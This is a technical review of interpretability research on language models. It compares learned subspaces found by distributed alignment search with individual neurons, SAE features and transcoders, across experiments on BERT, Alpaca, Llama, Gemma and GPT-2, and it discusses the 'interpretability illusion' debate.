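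Geiger and colleagues tested for this by keeping the first rotation fixed and training a second one inside the subspace it had identified. They trained the second rotation to isolate the first object, $w$, in half of the subspace's dimensions. If the subspace stored the objects separately, swapping that half should replace $w$ and leave $x$ in place.

The attempt failed in the equality network, where IIA was 0.50 or 0.51 for every number of dimensions they tried. They conclude that the network encodes an abstract relation of equality and doesn't merely store the objects. This conclusion relies on a failed search, which is weaker evidence than a successful one. Sutter and colleagues also scored only about 50% for the first object, even with non-linear maps. But further experiments led them to think that the hidden states do encode the object and that their maps weren't powerful enough.

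Even if the subspace doesn't store the objects, it may carry more than whether they match. The hand-built ReLU network in Geiger's tutorial, which again gives four neurons to each pair, is an example. Its objects have two coordinates, and the first four neurons hold the positive and negative parts of the coordinate differences between $w$ and $x$. These neurons are all zero if $w$ and $x$ match, and otherwise they record how the two differ. The network still agreed with the high-level model on all 2,048 sampled interventions.

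The trained network passed the equality test and failed the search for separate objects. A layer that stores the difference between the two objects would do the same, because the objects can't be recovered from their difference alone. So the experiments don't show whether the network's first layer represents whether the objects are equal or something closer to how far apart they are.

### One changed word in BERT

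The second experiment again uses BERT and the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in a single word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so if people are not playing sitars, it doesn't follow that they are not playing instruments.

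A short program solves the task by determining whether the first word entails the second, checking for a negation, and reversing the first result if it finds one. Geiger and colleagues used the entailment result and the negation result as the high-level variables. BERT answered every training and test example correctly. The researchers searched the 768-dimensional vector of a special marker in the input, because the network computes its final answer from that marker's vector in the last layer.

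| Stored variables | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and entailment between the words | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Entailment between the words | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

These DAS scores use 256 dimensions per variable, so the two variables together take up two thirds of the vector. In layer 9, the program fits perfectly. The neurons closest to the learned rotations scored between 0.47 and 0.51 in all three layers.

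Unlike in the equality network, the model that stores an object (here, one of the two words) scores close to the best model, at 0.96. The second rotation explains why. Geiger and colleagues used it to search for a word's identity inside the subspace for entailment, and IIA was 0.97 or 0.98, depending on the number of dimensions. The apparent representation of the relation between two words was, in their phrase, a "data structure" containing the two words.

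For example, suppose the base contains the words "car" and "vehicle" and the source contains "minicab" and "taxi", so that the first word entails the second in both. If the subspace stored only the relation, swapping any part of it would make no difference. If it stores the words and we replace only the second one, the pair becomes "car" and "taxi", and the first word no longer entails the second.

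But the subspace could also pass these swaps without storing which words were in the pair. To avoid unclear cases such as "car" and "tree", Geiger and colleagues chose new pairs in which one word was more general than the other. For such pairs, the network could store a number for how general each word is and compare the two. IIA depends only on final answers, so the experiment can't distinguish this from storing the words themselves. Either way, the subspace has parts that hold information about the individual words, and the perfect score for "entailment" didn't reveal them.

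*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, an independent replication, repeats the search on a BERT model trained in the same way, looking for both variables in layer 9 with 256 dimensions each. Over three random seeds, IIA was 0.89, 0.87 and 0.95, somewhat lower than the original 1.00. The post suggests that small differences in data sampling or in splitting the text into tokens are the likely cause. All three scores are far above chance, but they make the exact 1.00 seem less reliable.

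Geiger and colleagues likewise report the best of three seeds for every DAS score, and the scores in their tables are for the data on which they trained the rotation. Testing on the training data hardly matters for the equality network. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable angles, far too few to memorize 640,000 examples, and Sutter and colleagues confirmed the pattern on held-out data. Memorization is a more serious possibility for BERT, with about 295,000 angles and only 24,000 examples. The replication provides some evidence against it. When the predicted answers were shuffled among the examples, IIA was 0.51 and the loss stayed almost nine times as high as with the correct answers. A rotation that could memorize 24,000 arbitrary answers should have done so here. A BERT model with random weights did no better than chance.

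### How good were the neuron baselines?

The claim that DAS finds structure that single neurons miss also depends on how thoroughly Geiger and colleagues searched the neurons. Their brute-force search assigned each variable only windows of neighbouring neurons, such as neurons 1 to 8, so it covered few of the possible groupings. The order of the neurons in such a layer is arbitrary. If someone shuffled the eight neurons in Geiger's hand-built network, together with their weights, every neuron would still do exactly what it did before, but a search over windows would probably miss the perfect alignment.

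A layer of 16 neurons has 12,870 subsets of eight, and only nine of them are windows of adjacent neurons. If each variable gets eight neurons and the windows may not overlap, the search can only assign the first half to one variable and the second half to the other, or the reverse. For BERT, Geiger and colleagues tried windows at only five starting positions in the 768-dimensional vector.

The paper's own results show that the search over windows of neurons missed better alignments. In the first layer of the equality network, the best window scored 0.60 for the two relations, but another alignment to individual neurons, using those closest to the learned rotation, scored 0.73.

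The score of 0.73 is also not necessarily the best that individual neurons can achieve. To find the closest neurons, Geiger and colleagues take the largest entry of $R$ in absolute value, pair that neuron with that rotated coordinate, cross out the row and column, and repeat. They never optimize IIA over the choice of neurons. Their choice can also depend on how the axes are oriented within each subspace, which doesn't affect any swap. A better method would measure how much of each neuron's axis lies in a variable's subspace, by summing the squares of the neuron's entries in the corresponding rows of $R$. This sum doesn't depend on the axes chosen within the subspace, and it is 0 or 1 for every neuron if each variable's subspace is made up of whole neurons. For the direction that carries $V_1$ in the 20° network, the sum is 0.88 for the first neuron and 0.12 for the second.

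The same problem affects another of their arguments, because large rotation angles don't show that two variables share neurons. They report that the learned rotations turn most of the axes, and take this as a sign that the representations are highly distributed. But in the hand-built network, a rotation could turn every axis by mixing the first four neurons among themselves and the last four among themselves, and it would still give the same perfect score as the neurons.

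In the preprint, all nine brute-force scores for BERT are identical to the nine for the equality network. Two such different networks are very unlikely to produce the same nine scores, so one row is probably a copying error. Anyone using the BERT baseline should first check it against the version Geiger and colleagues published in 2024 in the proceedings of the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning. The near-chance scores for the closest neurons don't have this problem, but they have the weaknesses of the closest-neuron procedure.

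Sutter and colleagues searched the neurons more carefully. They started with an empty set for each variable and added one neuron at a time to each set, choosing the neurons from anywhere in the layer that most reduced the loss at each step. Neurons still generally did worse than the other two kinds of alignment they compared, rotations and non-linear maps. This is better evidence than the original comparison that rotations help in the equality task, although choosing neurons one at a time can miss a group that works only as a whole.

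For a network this small, one could settle the question for equal groups by testing all 12,870 ways to give eight of the 16 neurons to one variable and the other eight to the second. The brute-force search took 31 seconds for 32 candidate alignments, so this would take about three and a half hours.

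## How well do individual neurons explain language models?

The experiments on the equality network and BERT compared DAS with rather weak searches over neurons, and each network had learned only one task. Researchers have since compared neurons with learned directions in general-purpose language models. Learned subspaces usually represent a named variable better than neurons do, but a few hundred neurons, and sometimes fewer than ten, can account for a behaviour.

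### A price check in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes if an item's cost was within a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly.

With activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, there are too many subspace sizes to try by hand, so Wu and colleagues let gradient descent choose the size as well, and called the result Boundless DAS. Each variable gets the rotated coordinates between two movable boundaries. A sharp boundary would give gradient descent nothing to follow, so the boundaries start out blurred. For variable $j$, coordinate $k$ takes the share

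$$M_{j,k} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k-b_j}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1}-k}{\beta}\right)$$

of its value from the source. Here $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$ are the boundaries, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The share is close to 1 well inside the boundaries and close to 0 well outside them. During training $\beta$ shrinks and the edges sharpen, until each coordinate belongs to the variable completely or not at all. In successful runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 directions.

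They compared four high-level models, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

| Stored variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

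A rotation trained on one pair of limits (5.49 and 8.49 dollars) also worked on another (2.51 and 5.51 dollars), with an IIA of 0.95. In a model with random weights, the search for a rotation reached an IIA of at most 0.69, barely above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. The IIA fell to zero in every such transfer test on that model.

This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with each limit. But a random rotation mixes all 4,096 neurons, so this control shows only that the learned directions work better than random ones, not how well individual neurons would have worked.

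### A benchmark with a learned neuron baseline

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, made that comparison. One part of it measures how well a method locates a named variable in a language model.

In one task, the prompt states that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with four lettered options. The high-level model finds the position of the correct option, then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base prompt, with the letter D, and second in the source prompt, with the letter R. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the letter of the base's second option. Swapping in the source's letter should make it answer R.

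Mueller and colleagues chose neurons by training a mask with one switch per neuron. Each switch determines whether the neuron's value comes from the base or the source. Training sets the switches so that the network's outputs match the high-level model's as often as possible. The mask can select any set of neurons in the vector, whereas the original DAS experiments used windows of neighbouring neurons. In nearly all the tests, these neurons are coordinates of the residual stream.

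They trained the same kind of mask on the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a few active features out of a large learned set:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b.$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. There are usually many more features than neurons, so an SAE can in principle separate concepts that no rotation can. The smallest example of superposition had one neuron, $h = f_1 - f_2$. An SAE with the features $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ reconstructs $h$ exactly as their difference. Swapping the first feature gives the predicted output for eight of the nine pairs of allowed inputs, while swapping $h$ gives it for five. The remaining pair would require both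 concepts to be present at once, which the neuron can't represent.

The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. ARC is a set of school science questions with four options. RAVEL asks about cities, and its variables are a city's continent, country and language.

| Task and variable | Gemma-2 2B: DAS | Neurons | SAE | Llama-3.1 8B: DAS | Neurons | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
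| Colours, letter | 95 (100) | 89 (100) | 76 (89) | 90 (99) | 85 (98) | 74 (99) |
| Colours, position | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 48 (57) | 78 (93) | 57 (66) | 56 (66) |
| ARC, letter | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) |
| ARC, position | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) |
| RAVEL, continent | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 69 (77) | 64 (69) | 64 (73) |
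| RAVEL, country | 57 (67) | 50 (64) | 48 (56) | 54 (61) | 52 (61) | 51 (55) |
| RAVEL, language | 63 (70) | 53 (57) | 52 (56) | 60 (66) | 57 (59) | 48 (53) |

Averaged over layers, DAS beats the neurons in all 14 comparisons, by 2 to 23 points. In the best layer, the neurons tie with DAS twice and beat it twice. Both wins are for the letter on ARC, where swapping the whole vector scores 100%. A mask that switches on every neuron would get the same score, so the high scores don't show that the letter has its own neurons.

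The position is a harder test, since swapping the whole vector scores at most 74% in these two models. The neurons score 66% to 82% in their best layers, and DAS scores 84% to 96%.

At least one of the neuron scores is lower than it could be. On the colour questions, Llama's best layer scores 66% with the mask but 69% with the whole vector, which the mask could have selected. The mask may have overfitted, since there were only about 100 training examples. DAS also scores lower than it could on ARC letters in Gemma. It scores 94% at its best layer and the neurons score 99% at theirs, although a rotation with enough dimensions can match any set of neurons.

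The benchmark has two other tasks. On the carry in two-digit addition, DAS and the neurons both did poorly, with averages within two points of each other. The other task uses attention heads in GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The variables are the giver's position and name, and the score is a squared error, so lower is better. DAS scored 1.93 for position and 2.19 for name, and the neurons scored 2.05 and 2.23.

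SAE features averaged higher than neurons in only one of the table's 14 comparisons and trailed by as much as 14 points in others. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose. DAS has an advantage over both because it constructs directions to fit the variable, while the mask can only select from existing units.

### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

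Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used an MLP block's activations (its hidden neurons), which have a privileged basis, instead of the block's output to the residual stream. They suspected that earlier studies had underrated neurons by using the output's coordinates as their neuron baseline.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that need a verb in the right number. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", although the nearest noun is plural. They looked for a small circuit, a set of units that is enough for the behaviour:

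1. Estimate how much each unit contributes to the model's preference for the correct verb.
2. Keep the $k$ units with the highest estimates and set each of the others to its average over a set of sentences.
3. Measure how much of the preference remains on new sentences.

If $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect verb, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

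$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every unit set to its average. If $m$ is 5 for the full model, 1 with every unit averaged and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is $3.6/4 = 0.9$. They also checked the reverse. If one averages the circuit's units and keeps all the others, little of the preference should remain.

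Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, but Arora and colleagues closed this gap by improving the first step, which estimates each unit's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages this estimate over several points between a singular and a plural version of the sentence. Their replacement, RelP, treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for a given sentence and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

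RelP uses a simplified model only to rank the neurons, and the tests ran on the original model, so RelP's approximations can't have inflated the scores. Neurons also have a practical advantage over SAE features, because an SAE's reconstruction of the activations leaves an error that its features don't explain.

### From Dallas to Austin

Subject–verb agreement depends on one fact about the sentence. Arora and colleagues also studied a computation with an intermediate step by asking an instruction-trained version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model presumably goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

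Their method picked out 257 influential neurons. In an earlier project, a language model had written a short description of each neuron based on the text that activates it. They hand-picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups labeled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some of the neurons fit their labels only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons is described as "words ending in 'un'".

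They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", at least one factor changed the model's top answer, and the changes fit the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state.

One "say a capital" neuron had a consistent effect across 50 multi-step questions whose answer is a state capital. In most of them, scaling the neuron's activation to between 0 and 2 times its normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". A single neuron can thus help determine whether the model takes the last step, from state to capital.

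Suppressing the "Texas" neurons gives weaker evidence than an interchange intervention would. It shows that they push the model towards Texas, but a variable for the state must also be able to take the value California. To test for such a variable, an experimenter could copy the values of a fixed set of neurons from a question about Oakland into the Texas question and see whether the model answers "Sacramento". The explanation also includes only 23 of the influential neurons and leaves out 234 others. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

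### Do the same neurons recur?

A circuit that works for one question may not work for the next. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks and five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of MLP neurons as its circuit. Neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. When they used whole MLP blocks and attention heads as units instead, the figure was 78% or 89%, depending on how they ranked the units.

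However, zeroing the shared neurons usually reduced accuracy much more than zeroing a random set of the same size. It also reduced accuracy on their own task by an average of 27 to 29 percentage points more than zeroing another task's neurons did. For whole blocks and heads, this difference was only 1 to 5 points. Li and Subramani also tried SAE features in one model, and the features behaved much like neurons.

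The low reuse is compatible with the 200-neuron circuit. A circuit with 10% of the neurons in these models contains 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, so even 4% of it is about a thousand. A small set of shared neurons could perform the task while thousands of less important ones vary from example to example. But on one task, completing a sentence with the right person's name, removing the shared neurons made no difference.

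In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons without choosing tasks in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, recorded the five most influential MLP neurons in each layer for each prompt, and put neurons that appeared together unusually often into "communities". They then tested on new prompts whether removing a community changed the model's prediction, and whether keeping it while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction.

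The clearest case is a community of six neurons, one in each of six layers, that makes the model continue with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions don't change. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they instead kept those six and four others that are active on most kinds of text, and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

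An experimenter who removed these six neurons one at a time would have missed them, because removing any one left the mean divergence at 0.06 or 0.07. The strongest neuron and any one of several partners nearly preserve the prediction, but two weaker neurons can also replace the strongest one. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. Other communities have less redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

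For 10.3% of new prompts, some community of at most 128 neurons passed these tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For 3.3% of prompts, a single community passed in at least twelve layers at once. These figures cover only part of each computation, since Shilov and colleagues intervened only at the last position of the prompt and left the other layers intact. Among the communities they classified, the most frequent roles were handling common phrases, such as "each other", and suppressing particular words. Under 4% performed retrieval or computation. The prompts for which no community passed may depend on computations spread over many neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

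### Transcoder features that match neurons

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, using a few active features out of a large learned set. Researchers use transcoders to replace neurons with units that are easier to interpret.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features in 13 publicly available transcoders are copies of neurons. They compared each feature's input and output weights with those of every neuron in the block, and called the feature a "neuron feature" if both sets of weights pointed in nearly the same direction as one neuron's. Current models typically use gated MLPs, whose neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treated the two signs of a neuron as separate units.

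Neuron features were a minority, but they were active more than ten times as often as the other features. In the later layers, they made up over half of all feature activations in most of these transcoders. This share depends heavily on the transcoder's training, though. It was only 13% to 25% in a series of transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves for one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

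Neuron features were also more reproducible. Two transcoders with 32,000 features each, trained from different random starts, had about 9,800 features in common, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features each, the number shared rose only to 22,000, close to the block's 20,480 neurons if each sign counts separately. The non-neuron features may therefore reflect the random start more than the network.

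But transcoders find some concepts that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the selected transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, compared with close to 0% for neurons. Three neurons that respond to "red" also respond to unrelated things, and transcoder features that combine two to four neurons isolate the colour better. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder across their full range.

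### From MLP neurons to residual-stream directions

The benchmark and the circuit studies tested different layers. The benchmark's neurons are mostly coordinates of the residual stream, while Arora, Shilov and their colleagues used the hidden neurons of the MLP blocks. A variable can have its own neuron in the block and lose it in the stream. Let two MLP neurons $m_1$ and $m_2$ carry $V_1$ and $V_2$, and let the block write them into two coordinates of the stream:

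$$r_1 = 0.94\,m_1 - 0.34\,m_2, \qquad r_2 = 0.34\,m_1 + 0.94\,m_2.$$

This is the 20° network with MLP neurons in place of the inputs, so swapping $r_1$ mixes the two variables, while swapping $m_1$ does not. DAS can therefore outperform neurons in the stream even if the variable had its own neuron one step earlier. The hundredfold difference between circuits of MLP activations and circuits of MLP outputs in the same model is consistent with this.

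Feucht and colleagues found 28 addition neurons that connect the two layers in a real model. Shilov and colleagues explain that these are MLP neurons whose output weights point into the subspaces of the stream that DAS had identified. Ranking neurons by influence, without DAS, recovers many of the same ones. The top 40 neurons in that layer include 17 of the 28 for plain addition and 14 of the 15 that matter for weekdays.

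The studies also tested different claims. A circuit study tests whether a small set of neurons is enough for a behaviour, while the benchmark tests whether a named variable has its own neurons. A network can fail the benchmark's test completely even when half its neurons give perfect faithfulness. In the 45° conjunction network, keeping only the second of the two neurons reproduces every output, which gives a faithfulness of 1, but no division of the neurons between $V_1$ and $V_2$ does better than swapping nothing.

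For the same reason, the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement don't show that a language model keeps its variables in separate neurons. A more direct test would be to train the benchmark's neuron mask on MLP activations and check whether it can isolate a variable such as the position of the correct option. The variable might still fail this test if attention heads had written it into the residual stream without using any MLP neurons.

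### Training networks to make the assumption true

Instead of searching a finished network for a variable, one can choose its neurons in advance and train the network to use them. This is interchange intervention training (IIT), the method that repaired the 2022 conjunction network in a single step. Geiger and colleagues fix an alignment between a variable $V$ and neurons $h$, then adjust the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

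$$L(\theta) = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathcal{B}_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b),\; \mathcal{N}^{\theta}_{h\leftarrow h(s)}(b)\Big).$$

For each base $b$ and source $s$, the network is trained to produce the same output after the swap as the high-level model does after the same swap. Each training step updates the weights through the base run, to improve how the network uses the inserted value, and through the source run, to improve how it computes that value. One can add the loss on these swaps to the ordinary loss for correct answers.

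If the loss is zero on every pair, the network and the high-level model agree after every swap, so the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. The converse doesn't hold. The repaired conjunction network passes every swap but still has a positive loss, because the loss also depends on how far each output is from the threshold.

Geiger and colleagues tried IIT on three tasks. In the first, the input is four handwritten digits in a square, and the top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The high-level model has a variable for each digit. If the top left digit is a 5, for example, the answer is the bottom left digit, so swapping the bottom left variable should change the answer, but swapping the top right one should not. In the other two tasks, a network followed commands in a grid world, and BERT judged the relation between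 two sentences.

They compared IIT with two other ways of training with the high-level model. One added training examples generated from the high-level model, and the other trained the network to predict the variables' values from its internal activations. The second method, like a probe, doesn't ensure that the network uses the information. In all the experiments, IIT did best at matching the high-level model after swaps and at generalizing to systematically different test inputs. But the experimenter has to know a suitable algorithm before training starts, so IIT can't be used to find out how an existing language model works.

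In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This method doesn't require researchers to specify an algorithm in advance. Neurons and residual-stream coordinates in the resulting circuits often corresponded to recognizable concepts. However, at a given size, a model with sparser weights performs worse. Larger models improved this trade-off between sparsity and capability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

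The conjunction networks show why a penalty on non-zero weights favors variables that line up with individual neurons. The plain network, with $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$, has four non-zero weights, two in each layer. Rotating its hidden layer by 20° gives it six, so the penalty favors the unrotated network. But the one-neuron network, with $h = x_1 + x_2$, needs only three. In the sparsest of these networks, then, $V_1$ doesn't exist in the hidden layer.

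## Can a search over directions find a concept the network does not use?

DAS can confirm a correct high-level model that a test on neurons would reject. It might also confirm a wrong one, because gradient descent picks from infinitely many directions the ones that produce the answers the experimenter asked for. One way to look for such false positives is to run the search on an untrained network. Its weights are random and its answers are no better than chance, so it has no algorithm for the search to find.

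Geiger and colleagues ran this control for the equality task when they introduced DAS. In small untrained networks, the search did no better than chance. But IIA rose as they widened the hidden layer far beyond the 16 numbers in the input, even though the networks still answered at chance level.

A wider layer probably helps the search in two ways. A wide random layer computes many different non-linear functions of the input, so one weighted combination of neurons may distinguish matching pairs from others while another happens to change the output. The search also has more angles to adjust, about 524,000 for a rotation of 1,024 neurons, which makes it easier to memorize the training examples.

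Width alone doesn't produce a high score, though. In the controls, BERT and Alpaca with random weights scored at or near chance, although their layers have 768 and 4,096 neurons. The baseline depends on the architecture and the task, so a researcher has to measure it on an untrained copy of the network under study.

### A direction made of two idle neurons

A trained or hand-built network can mislead the search too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden neurons:

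$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad o = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network outputs its input, and the third neuron does the work. The first neuron also copies the input, but the output ignores it. The second is always zero, although any other value would change the output. With base input 1 and source input 5, swaps have these results:

| Swapped | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
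| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the direction has the value $1/\sqrt2$ on the base and $5/\sqrt2$ on the source. Adding the difference along the direction raises both $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 2. The change in $h_1$ has no effect on the output, but the change in $h_2$ raises it by twice as much, from 1 to 5. This works for every pair of inputs, so the direction scores as well as the third neuron.

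Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction "causally disconnected" and the second's "dormant". The sum of the two directions varies with the input because of the first neuron and affects the output because of the second, although neither neuron does both.

One might conclude that $h_3$ is the real carrier of the input and the diagonal direction an impostor. In this network, however, that depends on the choice of axes. Consider the rotated coordinates

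$$y_1 = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{h_1-h_2+2h_3}{\sqrt6}, \qquad y_3 = \frac{-h_1+h_2+h_3}{\sqrt3}.$$

In these coordinates, the output is $\sqrt2\,y_1 + \sqrt3\,y_3$. On ordinary inputs $y_3$ is always zero, so $y_1$ carries the input to the output, $y_2$ is disconnected and $y_3$ is dormant. The diagonal direction now has the role the third neuron had. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and call the distinction artificial in their example, but they argue that it is real in a transformer, where a similar change of axes would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream.

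### A direction in GPT-2

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John in the MIB benchmark. The model should complete each sentence with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to select the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but the research found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues still ran DAS on this block's hidden neurons, looking for one direction that carries the repeated name's position.

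The two sentences in each pair differed only in the order of the first two names. After a successful swap, the model should prefer the repeated name. The researchers measured the model's preference for the correct name in log-odds and calculated what percentage of it the swap removed. At 0% the preference is unchanged, and above 100% the model prefers the repeated name on average.

| Swapped | Preference removed | Repeated name predicted |
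|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The model normally favors the correct name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference leaves about 6.5 to 1, a large effect for a single direction. But swapping the whole hidden layer, which includes this direction, slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. An MLP block can have many disconnected directions. This one converts 3,072 hidden neurons into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 of the layer's dimensions have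 no effect on the output.

The comparison with the whole layer doesn't rule out that the direction carries the position and the rest of the layer cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely. They argue that such a direction should exist in nearly every MLP block between two components exchanging a signal, and it would be strange if all these blocks contained two copies of the signal that cancelled exactly.

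They don't reject DAS as such. The direction it found in the residual stream kept most of its effect after they removed the disconnected part. They also computed a direction in the stream from how the later heads distribute their attention, without training on any swaps, and it removed 111.5% of the preference. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the stream carries the position in a single direction.

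### Is "illusion" the right word?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, consider such directions ordinary in distributed representations. They argue that nothing prevents inputs from producing activations along directions that later weights ignore. A good direction can therefore have a disconnected part.

To show this, they apply the test of removing the disconnected part to the third neuron of the three-neuron network. The output depends only on the direction $(0, 2, 1)$, and the part of the third neuron's axis that lies along it is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping along this part with base 1 and source 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the third neuron counts as an illusion, even though the network uses it to compute the output.

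However, the calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues swap along the subspace that this part spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1. The output is then exactly 5, and the third neuron passes. Rescaling removes the discrepancy in this example, although Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that it would make the discrepancy larger.

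Rescaling doesn't fix the test, because the diagonal direction then passes too. Only one direction affects the output, so after rescaling, the diagonal direction and the third neuron have the same remaining part. Without rescaling, the diagonal direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the third neuron's 1.8. Neither version of the test singles out the working neuron, so the broader objection holds in this network.

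Wu and colleagues also object that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The directions in MLP layers changed at most 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 is right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues would regard an IIA that low as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by pointing out that several components often share a signal. A component that removes half the preference may not change any answers by itself, but three such components together would.

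A researcher who relied on IIA would not have been misled in this case. But the low IIA doesn't explain how one direction can have a much larger effect than the layer that contains it. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the paper it criticizes.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies this discrepancy in general. It shows that if a layer's state is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. So if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an effect in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 example, the rest would contribute about −55%, since $46.7 - 55 \approx -8$.

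DAS tends to find such parts because its cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, even after the swap has the full effect of the source input. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this at the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state gives exactly the source's output. For movie reviews in the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping one DAS direction had three times the effect of changing the entire input. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

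They then changed only the training objective, so that it penalized any difference from the effect of changing the input. In fourteen models, this brought the effect of the learned direction close to that of swapping the whole state, so the excess comes largely from the objective. Inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy had more effect than swapping the whole state at most locations, including some where the whole-state swap had no significant effect.

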